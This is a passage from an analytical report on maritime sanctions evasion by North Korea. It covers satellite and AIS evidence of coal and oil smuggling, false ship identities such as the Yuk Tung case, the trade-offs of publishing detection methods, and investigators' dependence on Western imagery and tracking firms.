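South Korea obtained a similar result in 2024 when it stopped the De Yi, a stateless ship of about 3,000 tons, off its south coast. The Korea Daily's *South Korea imposes sanctions on Hong Kong company, North Korean ship* reports the finding that the ship left China on 18 March, turned off its AIS and took on 4,500 tons of North Korean coal. According to VOA's *북한인권단체 "북한, 석탄 불법 수출 지속…중·러 해상망 통해 제재 회피"*, the De Yi passed electronic equipment to the North Korean ship Tok Song before taking the coal from it in waters near Nampo. An image of the two ships side by side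 would probably have shown the coal but not the electronics. The Tok Song was still sailing in 2026.

Officials who have a ship do not always tell the public what they found, as the Prada case showed.

### The figures for 2025

The Korea Times reported that South Korea's National Intelligence Service estimated North Korea's 2025 coal exports at about 1.5 million tonnes and believed that North Korea had recently tried to sell more by labelling the coal as Russian. Neither this figure nor the agency's oil estimate for the same year came with a method, a ship count or any images.

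The Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights (NKHR), a campaign group in Seoul, called 1.5 million tonnes a "bare minimum". Reuters' *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) gives the group's reasoning, which is that a bulk carrier holds about 39,000 tons, so the total amounts to fewer than forty shipments a year. The official figure may well be too low, but this calculation doesn't show it, because it assumes that all the ships are large. Ships the size of the Sophia, which can carry 17,400 tonnes, would need at least 86 voyages to move the same coal, and cargoes like the De Yi's would take about 330, or nearly one a day.

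NKHR's own evidence comes from satellite images of Nampo, Chongjin, Wonsan, Rason and Kimchaek, which it examined with Data Desk, a British research group. They counted 3,756 sightings of vessels more than 80 metres long in 2025, compared with 783 in 2019. At Nampo alone, sightings rose from 554 to more than 3,000. A ship that stays in port for a week can appear in several images, so some reports were wrong to describe these figures as numbers of ships.

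Analysts record more sightings when they examine more images, even if the port is no busier. Reports on the study by Reuters, NK News and The Korea Times (*N. Korea's port activity jumps fivefold since 2019, suggesting illicit coal trade*, 2026) give the yearly totals but not the number of images examined, and none mentions a correction for this. Cloud often hides Nampo in summer, as NK News' *Imagery reveals near-constant activity at North Korean coal terminal in October* points out, so optical satellites would yield more sightings in a year with a clear summer.

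A separate study, *Quantifying Increases in Maritime Activity in Information-Denied Environments Using Open-Source SAR Data* (Johnson, 2025), avoids the problem by counting ships per image. Johnson used 494 free radar images of the river around Nampo from 2015 to 2025. His program marked every bright patch on the water roughly the size of a large ship. He left out January and February, when river ice produces false echoes. He checked 52 randomly chosen images by hand, and the program's count differed from his by an average of 0.81 ships per image. His check relied partly on the same radar images, so it could have missed errors that also affected the program, such as two ships so close together that they look like one.

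Johnson found 100 to 150 large vessels per image in recent years, three to four times as many as in 2015 to 2019. Nampo has therefore become much busier, and most of the more than fivefold increase that NKHR found there is probably real. The rest may come from extra images, the choice of area, or the base year, since Johnson found a temporary dip at the bulk and container terminals in 2019. The number of sightings also depends heavily on the number of images. At Johnson's figures, an analyst who counted every ship would reach 3,000 sightings after only 20 to 30 images.

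Neither study separates coal carriers from other ships. Reuters notes that NKHR counted all cargo ships large enough to carry other goods, such as iron and weapons. Johnson's radar images are too coarse to distinguish types of ship, but he grouped the vessels by the terminal they were near. The number of ships rose gradually near the bulk and container terminals. Around the oil terminal, it more than quadrupled from its level before 2020, growing rapidly from 2023 to 2025. Some of Nampo's extra traffic is therefore probably tankers bringing in oil.

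Idle ships can also make a port look busy. In February and March 2020, as North Korea closed its borders against Covid-19, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, used radar and optical images to find more than a hundred motionless vessels anchored around Nampo, according to i-AML. Johnson's count rose briefly that year, while the Panel reported that coal shipments had largely stopped by the end of July.

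If both estimates of coal tonnage are right, North Korea exported more than twice as much coal in the first eight months of 2019 as in all of 2025, even though 2025 had almost five times as many sightings. One of the estimates may be badly wrong, or larger ships may not have come mainly for coal. Either way, the increase in sightings does not show that coal exports rose fivefold.

Only 14 to 33 per cent of the vessels visible in images also appeared in AIS records, which NKHR takes as a sign of deliberate evasion. Some of the missing ships were surely hiding, but crews also switch off their transmitters in port, and reception is uneven. The number of ships that do transmit may be rising too. Lloyd's List's *Why increasing North Korean shipments have sparked sanctions scrutiny concerns* found that more vessels were calling at North Korean ports with their AIS on, a change that coincided with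 Russia's increased support. NKHR also found that sanctioned ships made 25 calls at foreign ports in 2025, up from four in 2019, but the recorded number could have risen without any extra voyages if more ships left their AIS on.

The reopening of borders after Covid-19 explains the start of the growth in trade better than the Russian veto that ended the Panel in 2024, which NKHR links to the growth. Johnson dates the sustained rise at Nampo to 2022, two years before the veto. Chinese ships' share of foreign-flagged calls at North Korean ports was also about the same in 2018, at 92.9 per cent according to Segye Ilbo's *北 상업선, 코로나 후 5배 넘게 포착*, as in 2025, when they made 29 of 32 calls. The end of the Panel may still have helped the rise continue.

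Even a ship known to have loaded coal in North Korea may have done so legally, because the ban does not cover Russian coal shipped through Rason. Sokolin's *North Korean illicit coal exports rising due to lax sanctions monitoring* describes the Jianxin Phoenix, a bulk carrier nearly 190 metres long. NKHR found that it visited Rason at least seven times between May and August 2024 and delivered some 273,000 tons of coal to China. Satellite images suggest that this ship, or others like it, loaded there at least twenty times up to June 2026, which would total 780,000 tons at 39,000 tons a voyage.

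Yet the ship repeatedly stopped transmitting before it reached Rason and started again on the way to China. NKHR argues that this "defeats the verification basis on which the exemption rests", because North Korean coal could be mixed into the Russian stockpile without anyone noticing. It is suspicious for a ship with a lawful cargo to stop transmitting, though its owner may simply fear Western sanctions on trade with Russia. Rail records from the border could show how much Russian coal arrived at the port. If the ships took away more than the trains brought in, the extra coal came from somewhere else.

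More recent ship movements in the other direction raise the same doubt about origin. *Uptick in North Korean ships at Russian port suggests coal smuggling scheme* (Sokolin, 2026) reported in November that at least thirteen North Korean ships, several of them under sanctions, had broadcast positions near a coal terminal in the Russian Far East over the previous month. The pattern fits the spy agency's belief that North Korea is passing off its coal as Russian. The positions alone do not show whether the ships arrived full or empty, but images of their hulls on arrival and departure could.

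## How evasion tactics changed as investigators published their methods

Ships that trade illegally with North Korea have changed how they hide several times since 2018. Some changes came soon after investigators publicly explained how they were catching ships, so smugglers may have read the reports and adapted. But the COVID-19 pandemic, new sanctions listings, naval patrols and a new supply of Russian oil may also have played a part in those years, and the evidence that publicity caused a change is much stronger for some changes than for others.

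### Silence, paint and darkness

In 2018, a tanker supplying North Korea usually switched off its AIS, met a North Korean tanker in the East China Sea, often at night, and pumped its cargo across. Some crews also painted a false name on the hull, as the Shang Yuan Bao's did. Switching off AIS hid the ships from anyone relying on tracking data, but patrol ships, aircraft and satellites photographed many of these meetings. In November 2018 one government gave the UN Panel of Experts images of transfers from a 66-day period that summer, with some ships photographed on consecutive days. A government also told the Panel that North Korea was using about 23 tankers for these transfers, and that six of them made half of the transfers.

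Brokers arranged the meetings on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. In at least one case they sent coordinates instead of a ship's name. In another exchange, a photograph of the last four digits of a banknote confirmed the receiving ship's identity. An oil supplier told the Panel that brokers on WeChat had asked him at least twice in 2017 to switch off his ship's AIS. Those brokers were acting for tankers that refuelled fishing fleets, and the aim was to avoid detection of illegal fishing in Chinese protection zones. Ships in these waters were therefore already switching off AIS for reasons unrelated to North Korea.

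By early 2018, disabling AIS was also a known warning sign. The Panel's earlier reports had named it as an indicator of risk, and that February the US Treasury published a ten-page advisory on North Korea's evasion techniques, as reported in NK News' *U.S. releases advisory on North Korea's deceptive maritime practices* (2018). A minority of the region's oil traders required the ships they hired to transmit without interruption, so a tanker that went silent risked losing their business.

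### The Yuk Tung

On 30 March 2018 the 1718 Committee put the tanker Yuk Tung on its sanctions list because the ship had supplied a North Korean tanker in January. The committee also froze the assets of the ship's owner. After that, any careful fuel seller would have refused to deal with the Yuk Tung under its own name.

By 22 May at the latest, the Yuk Tung's crew were broadcasting from the East China Sea as the Maika, a Panama-flagged tanker with the IMO number 9033969. That number belonged to the Hika, a Comoros-registered tanker anchored off Lomé in West Africa, more than 7,000 miles away. The Yuk Tung and the Hika were sister ships, built in the same year by the same yard to the same design, so the Yuk Tung's hull would have matched old photographs of the Hika. The name and IMO number on the Yuk Tung's stern were changed to the Maika's, and the letters "YT" were removed from its funnel.

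The Maika also had a certificate of registry from Equatorial Guinea, which named a company in the Seychelles as the ship's owner. The company's address led to a ship manager in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, which told the Panel that it had set up the company for a "Mr. Lai" and was no longer in contact with him. Equatorial Guinea did not answer when the Panel asked whether the certificate was a forgery. A buyer or seller could have noticed that the flag on the certificate did not match the one the ship broadcast.

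The real Hika left the Gulf of Guinea on 24 July for the scrapyards of Chittagong, Bangladesh, and reached the beach there on 9 October. During the voyage, the name in its AIS signal changed to Mahika, one letter away from the false name, Maika. To anyone who looked up the IMO number, the difference would now look like a typing error or an ordinary renaming. The Maika had already been broadcasting for two months when the voyage began, so the real ship's name had changed to resemble the false one. That is difficult to explain unless somebody connected with the Hika knew of the plan. The Panel was investigating possible collusion between the two owners, whose ships had followed similar trading patterns in East Africa and Asia.

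On 28 October, nineteen days after the Hika reached the scrapyard, the Yuk Tung took on its 57,623 barrels from the tanker Ocean Explorer. The fuel, worth $5.7 million, came from Hin Leong, the region's leading oil trader, which had agreed to supply Yuantai Fuel Trading, a Singapore company it knew. Yuantai had been dealing with people who said they represented Golden Luxury, a company registered in Belize. Golden Luxury produced unverified papers naming a building-materials firm in the United Arab Emirates as its client.

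Hin Leong had little commercial reason to ask where the oil went next. Under the usual contracts in the region, the seller's liability ended when the oil passed the guardrail of the receiving ship. The Panel had written to Hin Leong in May 2018 to suggest a clause requiring proof of final delivery, but the company had not adopted it.

The disguise raised no alarm with the flag states, the tracking platforms, the American and Singaporean banks that handled the payments, or the British insurer of one of the ships. It was discovered after a government saw the transfer and reported it to the Panel on 11 November. The Panel compared ship tracks with scrapping records and found one IMO number in two oceans at once, and later a tanker still sailing under the number of a ship beached in Bangladesh. A second government supplied images of the altered stern and funnel. A routine search for duplicate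 IMO numbers could have raised suspicion in May, before any oil was transferred, although mistyped numbers would also have caused some false alarms.

Hin Leong and Yuantai cooperated with the investigation. On 10 December Hin Leong told the Panel that it had stopped its ship-to-ship operations and withdrawn its vessels from the East China Sea.

### Straight into Nampo, then offshore again

In 2019 larger foreign tankers, including the Viet Tin 01 and the Sen Lin 01, began sailing straight into the port of Nampo instead of meeting other ships at sea. Analysts first identified the Diamond 8 delivering oil to North Korea in September. Lim, who summarized the Panel's 2020 report for the South Korean newspaper Asia Economy, described the violations as "more brazen". Regular satellite images of the port exposed the practice, and the flag state's admission also exposed the Sen Lin 01.

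A direct delivery avoids the high seas, where patrols can photograph two ships side by side, but satellites can still photograph it. The Panel published images of Nampo's import terminal in March 2019, and foreign tankers kept going there. This suggests that smugglers were not mainly worried about appearing in a satellite photograph in a UN report.

The tanker Diamond 8 was idle from August 2020 to June 2021, and when it resumed work it no longer unloaded at Nampo. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) reports in *North Korea's Oil Terminals Come Back to Life* that the tanker probably loaded in Chinese waters and the Taiwan Strait, then sailed to a meeting point far from Nampo but inside North Korea's exclusive economic zone. North Korean tankers collected the oil there and carried it into port. RUSI ordered satellite images from Planet Labs, and one showed the Diamond 8 in the middle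 of a transfer in August 2021. Using an intermediary like this means the supplier doesn't have to meet a North Korean ship, and the North Korean ship doesn't have to leave its own waters.

Some of the intermediaries waited for their next job in Sansha Bay, where satellite images showed them at anchor with their AIS off. To connect such a tanker with North Korea, investigators needed evidence of what it did after it left the bay.

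For the New Konk, that evidence came partly from a false track. The Conversation's *We tracked a North Korean dark ship* reconstructs an oil transfer in July 2023. Signals sent under the ship's fake identities showed it loitering in the Yellow Sea for about a week, then stopped on the day of the transfer. They resumed shortly afterwards, reporting a position in the middle of the same sea, but satellite images placed the ship elsewhere. Like the Yuk Tung's crew, the New Konk's crew lied about their ship's identity, but they also lied about its position.

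According to Windward, the Panel's September 2023 report found the New Konk transmitting as the Lian, with an MMSI that began with Sierra Leone's three-digit country code, and the Diamond 8 transmitting as the Shunli. Windward adds that such false identities often belong to recently scrapped vessels. The Yuk Tung had used the same method, and ships were still using it more than four years after the Panel explained it in detail. Coal carriers used it too. RUSI's *Project Sandstone Report 3* traces a series of false identities that the Tae Yang used while possibly breaking sanctions.

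A more ambitious deception changes the official record as well as the signal. When the Panel inspected seized coal ships, it found that owners had deceived the International Maritime Organization into issuing new IMO numbers for old hulls. The ship's signal, painted markings and papers then match, and a search for duplicate numbers finds nothing because no other ship has that number. MarineLink's *Smugglers Fake Ship Identities to Evade North Korea Sanctions* reports that C4ADS, an American non-profit, published a study of this "vessel identity laundering" in September 2021 and considered it far more sophisticated than repainting a ship or faking its position. An analyst working from images has to recognize the old hull despite its new identity.

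### Second-hand tankers

North Korea has also bought ships that had no history of smuggling. According to NK Pro's *Seoul-based middleman suspected of transferring ship to North Korea*, the Panel investigated the tanker Daeho Sunrise, which a South Korean company sold to a middleman in Seoul, a "Mr. Chang", on 4 May 2021. The ship was then renamed. The Panel traced it through the sale, and the case became public when NK Pro obtained a draft of the Panel's report.

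Purchases on this scale have changed the fleet. The Korea Daily's *North Korea accelerates illegal ship acquisitions to evade sanctions, replacing older fleet* cites a count of 160 North Korean ships in 2024, 81 of them acquired illegally. Fewer than ten of the 160 were on the UN list, which includes more than fifty North Korean ships. Some of the other listed ships have probably been scrapped, and others may still be sailing under names that nobody has connected with them.

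### Did publication cause the changes?

Each change defeated a particular detection method, which is the main reason to think smugglers were responding to that method. But each change also has at least one other explanation.

| Change | What it helps to evade | Rival explanation | Evidence that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| False broadcasts instead of silence, from 2018 | Checks for gaps in AIS | The UN had listed the ship, so it needed a new identity | Whether ships that the Panel named, but the UN never listed, also changed identity |
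| Direct deliveries, 2019–2020 | Patrol ships and aircraft | Larger cargoes and fewer handovers | Patrol schedules set beside the dates of port calls |
| Transfers far from Nampo, 2021 | Satellite images of the port | Covid-19 measures at the port | Whether foreign tankers went back to Nampo once the measures ended |
| Buying second-hand tankers | Lists of known ships | An ageing fleet that needed replacing | The age and sanctions status of the ships that went out of service |
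| Loading oil in Russia, 2024 | Scrutiny of foreign intermediaries | Russia had become willing to sell | Russian sales records and prices |

The evidence that publicity changed tactics is strongest for the first change. The Yuk Tung's crew could have hidden the ship's position by switching off its transmitter. Instead they kept it on and sent plausible false data, which makes sense if they expected somebody to check for gaps in the signal. The timing also fits, since the US advisory came out in February 2018 and the false signal appeared by 22 May.

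The timing fits the sanctions listing just as well, since the Committee had listed the ship on 30 March. Hugh Griffiths, then the Panel's coordinator, blamed strong financial incentives to disguise sanctioned or blocked ships, according to a headline collected in NK News' *Information related to shipping in and around the DPRK*. The listing may explain why the Yuk Tung needed to pose as another ship, and the published warnings about AIS gaps may explain why it kept transmitting.

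The UN has added no ships to its list since 2018, according to The Korea Daily, and the Diamond 8 made its first known delivery in September 2019. A UN listing is therefore very unlikely to be the reason it borrowed the Shunli's identity. The reason could be public naming, the loss of its flag or fear of American sanctions.

A proper comparison would use many more ships. Fewer than five per cent of the people and organizations named in Panel reports were ever added to the UN list, according to RUSI's *UN Sanctions*. If the share is similarly low for ships, there should be plenty that the Panel named but the UN never listed. Researchers could use AIS archives to check when each ship first stopped transmitting or changed its name, then compare the ships that were named and listed with those that were only named. Sayari's *Hong Kong-Based Shipping Company Tied to North Korea-Flagged Coal Smuggling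 Vessel* describes a suitable small group, the 17 North Korean ships that NK Pro and RUSI found transferring coal at sea. Only four of them were under sanctions when Sayari wrote.

The pandemic explains the changes of 2020 and 2021 better than the publication of investigators' methods does. The Diamond 8 stopped work during the border closure, and RUSI attributed the later move offshore mainly to Covid-19 measures at the ports. Traffic at Nampo rose again as the country recovered. NK News' *North Korea ramps up fuel trade in second quarter from pandemic lows* counted eleven vessels at the main oil terminal between April and June, up from three in the same months a year earlier. The pandemic cannot explain the use of false identities, which began two years before it.

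Naval patrols probably influenced where ships met, separately from publicity, because a crew can see a warship without reading any report. But governments released many of the patrols' photographs, so a captain who avoided the East China Sea may have feared the patrol, the publicity or both. Patrols have continued since the Panel closed. The Maritime Executive's *New Zealand Conducts UN Patrol Targeting North Korean Sanctions Avoidance* describes a three-month deployment by the New Zealand navy.

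The dates in all of these comparisons are unreliable because investigators record a tactic when they first notice it, and they notice what they have learned to look for. The Panel had found owners obtaining new IMO numbers by deception before its March 2019 report, two and a half years before the C4ADS study made the practice better known. Dating the tactic from the study would put the two in the wrong order. Brokers' messages would be better evidence of motive than any ship track. If a broker had told a captain in 2018 to keep his AIS on because the UN was looking for gaps, that message would nearly settle the question of motive for that ship.

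### After the Panel's last report

The Panel stopped reporting in 2024, which allows a partial test of whether fear of appearing in a UN report had restrained smugglers or made them hide. If it had, they should have become more active or more open afterward.

The main evidence is *Sailing Sanctions*, the study by NKHR and Data Desk that also produced the port counts. NKHR published it on 30 June 2026. It combines interviews with 22 people, including former prisoners and officials, with satellite images and the tracks of 47 ships, according to ABC Color's *El comercio de carbón de Corea del Norte se intensifica* (2026). All Eyes on Wagner's summary of the study, also titled *Sailing Sanctions* (2026), describes the 47 as a mix of ships already under sanctions and others that behave similarly.

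Two of its findings are relevant to the test. Sanctioned ships made 25 calls at foreign ports in 2025, up from four in 2019. Lloyd's List's *North Korea's sanctioned fleet more active after UN watchdog goes dark* reports that the fleet hardly grew over that period, so the average ship was visiting foreign ports more often. Lloyd's List also reports 91 suspected ship-to-ship transfers in 2025, the most in eleven years. The Korea Times describes the 91 as cases involving ships under UN sanctions. Both descriptions could be true if the researchers counted only suspected transfers by sanctioned ships.

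The 91 transfers cannot be the total, because the United States counted at least 148 tanker deliveries between January and mid-August 2018 and attributed all of them to transfers at sea. If 91 is a record, it must be a record for the kind of transfer the researchers could detect, or for the ships they followed. Ship-tracking data show a meeting best when at least one ship is transmitting, so the count of transfers, like that of port calls, could have risen because crews left their AIS on more often.

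More open behaviour would still fit the idea that UN reports had made crews hide. But in 2025 Lloyd's List wrote that the "vast majority" of North Korea's coal and iron ore voyages to China still took place with no AIS signal or a false one. Crews can also broadcast their real positions as part of a deception. Those on the North Korean ships that did so near a Russian coal terminal in the autumn of 2026 may have wanted a record of having been there, if they meant to pass off North Korean coal as Russian.

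The choice of ships could also affect the trend. If the annual counts come from the 47 ships, and the researchers chose some of them for their recent activity, the counts would miss ships that smuggled in 2019 and have since been scrapped, so the early figures would be too low. Fixing the list of ships at the start of each year and following each group forward would give a fairer comparison.

The published comparison of port calls covers 2019 to 2025, which includes the border closure, the reopening, the growth of trade with Russia and the end of the Panel in April 2024. Yearly figures would show whether the rise began before that date. RFA (2023), an American-funded broadcaster, reviewed data in August 2023 on about 40 ships that were still active despite American sanctions, 26 of them tankers. The Panel was still operating then, and its reports had not kept these ships in port.

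If most of the extra port calls were in Russia, Russian policy would explain them more directly than the missing reports would. Russian policy is almost certainly the more direct explanation for oil. North Korean tankers had been loading at the Russian port of Vostochny since March 2024, before the Panel's mandate ended, according to Maritime Professional's *North Korea Oil Imports from Russia top U.N. Limits* (2024). High-resolution satellite images, AIS data and patrol photographs revealed the visits. A tanker that can load openly at a Russian terminal does not need an intermediary, a waiting area or another ship's name.

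The Open Source Centre, RUSI, NK News and others kept publishing after the Panel ended, but there was no longer a report that the whole Committee had to receive. In 2025 Lloyd's List argued that research on the trade had lost its "multilateral badge of objectivity" and that critics could now easily dismiss it as politically motivated. Crews were still about as likely to be photographed, but the change mattered a good deal to any who cared about what governments would do with the photographs.

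The 2026 figures are weak evidence that the Panel restrained smugglers, because Russia's decision to sell oil and the recovery from the pandemic probably account for more of the growth.

### Publishing methods or withholding them

The argument for keeping methods secret is that some are easy to counter. Anyone who reads the Panel's account of the Yuk Tung learns that investigators look at the letters on a funnel, compare IMO numbers and read scrapping records. Repainting a funnel takes a few hours, so investigators can use a reliable sign like this for longer if they keep it secret.

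The people who most needed to know about the Yuk Tung's disguise were traders, banks, insurers and ship registries, and there are too many of them to brief in confidence. The Panel recommended that traders examine the AIS history of every ship they intended to supply. The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, repeated the Yuk Tung's story in its own advisory to the shipping industry. Some results came from private letters, before anything was public. Hin Leong left the East China Sea while the investigation was still confidential, and Panama struck the Shang Yuan Bao off its register on 6 September 2018, after a letter from the Panel in August. These examples don't show that publication was necessary, but investigators can write only to companies and governments they have already identified.

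Secrecy would also have been hard to keep. NK Pro saw the Daeho Sunrise case in a draft, and the companies that sell tracking data advertise what they can detect. Windward announced that it had helped with sixteen cases in the Panel's spring 2023 report, which mentioned the company 38 times.

Another reason to publish methods is that findings are disputed. Russia and China rejected evidence as assumption, modelling or inaccurate information, and investigators cannot answer such objections well without explaining how they identified a ship. Explaining the method also lets the accused correct mistakes. When the Panel questioned the ship manager in Kaohsiung about other suspicious transfers, the firm answered that one of the ships involved was Chinese, not North Korean. That may or may not be true, but it is specific enough to check.

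Publicity has little effect when the governments concerned tolerate the trade. Sokolin writes that NK News reported a suspected Chinese freighter at Rason's coal pier in June 2024, and that the Russian embassy in Pyongyang later publicly described the role of the ship, the Jianxin Phoenix, in the coal trade. The ship was renamed the Golden Legend in December 2025 and was still loading at Rason in May 2026. It kept its IMO number, so analysts could follow it to a port near Guangzhou. Elsewhere, pressure may work without much publicity. Kim (2026) reports in *Cambodia seized three ships for carrying North Korean cargo, US says* that the American government cited the seizures as part of its efforts to strengthen Cambodia's enforcement.

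How much investigators should publish probably depends on what a method detects. A ship's hull is expensive to alter, and a tanker has to unload where there are pipes and tanks, so investigators lose little by explaining how they use hulls and unloading sites to track ships. They lose more by publishing the exact length of AIS gap that triggers an alert, the list of ships under watch or the places where they have ordered images for next week. In practice, the Panel's timetable delayed the release of some of this information, since four months passed between the Yuk Tung's transfer and the published report.

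A detection method may be worth publishing even if smugglers learn to evade it, as long as evasion becomes harder or riskier. Once traders check for duplicate IMO numbers, a smuggler has to obtain a new number by fraud. This requires an application, supporting documents and a hull that inspectors can compare with the paperwork. Each of these can expose the ship later, as the Panel found when it inspected the seized coal carriers.

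## Dependence on Western satellite and vessel-tracking companies

Most of the images and ship tracks in the North Korean cases came from a few companies and governments, nearly all in the United States or countries friendly to it. Investigators can therefore miss evidence that smugglers did not hide, because a supplier cuts off access, tracking coverage shrinks, or whoever chooses the images looks in the wrong places. An accused government can also reject the evidence because of its source.

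### Who supplied the Panel's evidence

The figure credits in the UN Panel of Experts' midterm report of September 2023 give a rough idea of the Panel's suppliers. Of the eighteen figures on ships and the companies behind them, nine credit Windward, an Israeli ship-tracking company, at least in part, and six credit an unnamed "Member State". Two credit Planet Labs, a Californian satellite company, and two credit Maxar, which now trades as Vantor. One credits S&P Global, which also issues IMO numbers. The Panel compiled four figures itself from invoices, company records and earlier findings, and took one from a video on social media.

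Governments supplied a larger share of the satellite images than of the ship tracks. Six of the eighteen figures appear to include a satellite image, and governments provided at least part of four of those six. The credits don't show who paid for the images, or how much imagery the Panel bought itself. For example, an image of the North Korean tanker A Sa Bong at Nampo on 2 May 2023 credits both a member state and Maxar, so a government may have bought it and passed it on.

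The Panel depended on governments most heavily for totals. One government gave it images and data on 25 North Korean tankers that made 46 deliveries between 1 January and 1 May 2023. The tankers would have delivered about 781,000 barrels if they were 90 per cent full, and would still have exceeded the annual cap at 60 per cent. A second government estimated deliveries of 80,000 tons for the first quarter, or 638,400 barrels at 7.98 barrels per ton, the rate the 1718 Committee was using by then. The first government thought imports had passed 500,000 barrels around 2 April, so the second government's estimate for the same three months was over a quarter higher. Two of the Panel's experts noted that both figures were estimates and might include deliveries that governments had reported lawfully.

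In individual cases, the Panel could check what a government told it. One government presumed that in March 2023 the tanker Shundlli had transferred 1,800 tons of oil to a North Korean tanker. The owner of the Midas, which had supplied the Shundlli, admitted to transferring only 1,000 tonnes and claimed that its whole cargo had gone to Chinese fishing boats and work ships. But the sellers' invoice for the Midas's cargo was for close to 1,800 tons, which supports the government's figure but doesn't prove where the oil ended up.

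In another case, the owner of the tanker Ever Glory denied that it had ever been alongside a ship named Shunli, the false name of the Diamond 8. A social media video that no satellite company controlled showed the two ships together. The Panel checked the video against tracking data and found that the language of the post matched the nationality of the Ever Glory's crew.

### How governments cut off images

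The United States buys commercial satellite images in bulk and shares them with allies through a portal called Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery. In March 2025, within days of President Trump pausing intelligence and military aid to Kyiv, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency suspended Ukraine's access to the portal, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025). Maxar confirmed that it had disabled access for Ukraine, DW (2025) reported on 7 March. Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025) quotes a Ukrainian user who said on 12 March that access was coming back.

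Several industry sources told Breaking Defense that the US government had not stopped their companies from photographing Ukraine. Instead, Ukraine lost access to images that Washington had paid for. The UN Panel of Experts faced the same risk whenever a government gave it images, because that government could stop at any time and for any reason.

The restrictions of 2026 also affected paying customers. After the United States and Israel began striking Iran in late February, Planet Labs in early March delayed new images of the Gulf states by 96 hours, but not images of Iran, according to an AFP report in Energy Daily. On 9 March it told customers that it was extending the delay to 14 days and adding Iran, according to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026). Vantor limited who could order new images of parts of the region or buy old ones. Both companies said at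 the time that no government had ordered the limits, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

On 4 April Planet announced that it would withhold images of Iran and the conflict region indefinitely because the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do so (Shakil 2026). The company would make exceptions case by case, mainly for urgent needs.

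Governments can restrict images by order or by request. Kurdistan24's *Planet Labs Halts High-Resolution Middle East Imagery Amid Ongoing Conflict* (2026) notes that US law allows limits on imaging companies on national security or foreign policy grounds, and treats Planet's decision as compliance with its licence. But Planet told customers, in an email quoted by the Free Press Journal, that the government had asked providers to act "voluntarily". The email is better evidence, and suggests that Washington did not use its legal power.

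It may not have needed to. In November the open-source analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs argued in *The New York Times* that government requests carry weight with these companies because the US government is their largest customer. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) summarizes their piece and adds that the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government, which could increase the government's leverage over them.

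SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on 5 July that Planet was restoring its Middle East images, but in late November Militarnyi still described the restoration as partial.

The US government asked for the restrictions, and some of the satellite evidence concerned its own actions. Abdel-Ghani (2026) reports in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* that, early in the war, satellite images showed American strikes on schools and homes, and more damage to American bases than the Trump administration had acknowledged. The restrictions also covered areas where US forces were not officially stationed, including parts of Gaza and Lebanon. Officials and members of Congress feared that Iran was using commercial images to choose targets. That fear may have been justified, but outsiders can't tell how much of the restricted area it explains.

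None of these restrictions covered North Korea, but a military crisis in Korea, where the United States has bases, could easily lead to a similar request. A 14-day delay would do little harm to a report published months after the events, but an investigator who first saw a tanker at Nampo two weeks late could no longer order a more detailed image of it there. An indefinite hold would limit investigators to images they had already bought or could get from other suppliers.

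### Fewer signals from the Chinese coast

Ship-tracking companies depend on shore receivers in the countries whose coasts they cover. In autumn 2021, as new Chinese laws on data security and personal information took effect, these companies lost much of their AIS data from shore stations in China. The industry generally blamed the laws, although neither was written for ship tracking. Satellites can still receive AIS signals off the Chinese coast, but heavy traffic there makes reception less reliable.

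The loss is only partial. In October 2026 the MarineTraffic website still showed the Nam San 8 off Ningbo-Zhoushan. According to VOA, the site also showed another UN-listed tanker, the Chon Ma San, in the area, with enough of its track to see that it had moved south.

Missing data matters more for small Chinese coastal ships. According to the UN Panel of Experts, North Korea acquired 14 vessels between January and May 2023, about 80 per cent of them former Chinese coastal ships, up from about half in 2022. Most had no IMO number because they had never been registered for international voyages. The Panel found "no commercially available evidence" of these sales until North Korea officially flagged the ships, and it could identify some of them only once they began transmitting in North Korean waters.

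The Chinese data limits may not have caused this gap, because a coastal ship without an IMO number leaves few records in any commercial database and its crew can switch off its AIS. But shore stations are the receivers most likely to record such a ship before it is sold, so losing their data makes the gap harder to fill.

The Panel therefore asked China for registration details, owners and customs records. China replied that several of the ships had left its register and that it had no information "on their exact whereabouts". It also found no port records for two other ships. Only the Chinese authorities could provide this information, and the Panel could not check their answers against independent tracking data.

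### Who chooses where to look

Satellites, aircraft and analysts find smuggling only where somebody has decided to look. In 2023 a member state gave the UN Panel of Experts a map of the waters where it believed illegal transfers were happening, and the Panel tracked ships in areas consistent with that map. The Panel was less likely to notice transfers elsewhere. The member state probably based its map on earlier sightings, so each new sighting inside the marked areas would make the map look more accurate than it was.

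The Panel also learned from a member state of a new area for coal transfers near Taishan Island. It looked beyond the areas governments had pointed to and reported transfers off North Korea's own coast, around Ch'o-do Island and farther north.

Companies' publication policies also affect what the public can see. Vantor gives journalists free images through its News Bureau programme, but has never given news outlets images of American, NATO or allied forces, according to The Spokesman-Review. The images it releases to the press therefore disproportionately show countries outside the American alliance system, which gives those countries a reason to complain, although the policy doesn't make Vantor's pictures of North Korean ships less accurate.

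In an interview reported in Asianet Newsable's *Planet Labs CEO Says Geopolitical Shifts, AI Are Reshaping Space Business*, Will Marshall, Planet's chief executive, said earlier satellites looked only at "the things people knew to look at", such as North Korea's nuclear facility. He presented Planet's satellites, which photograph all of the Earth's land every day, as a solution. Marshall has a commercial interest in this claim, but routine coverage does reduce the bias toward known sites because it includes ports that nobody suspected. The benefit is greatest at jetties and anchorages close to land. To find ships meeting in the middle of the Yellow Sea, someone still has to order an image there.

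### Evidence that a rival state rejects

An unnamed member state gave the UN Panel of Experts images of a train that the United States said had carried North Korean ammunition to Russia in November 2022. Russia replied that photographs from "one Member State" were not comprehensive evidence and did not show a violation, and that its own authorities had found none. The Panel obtained no further evidence and wrote in 2023 that it could not confirm what the train was carrying.

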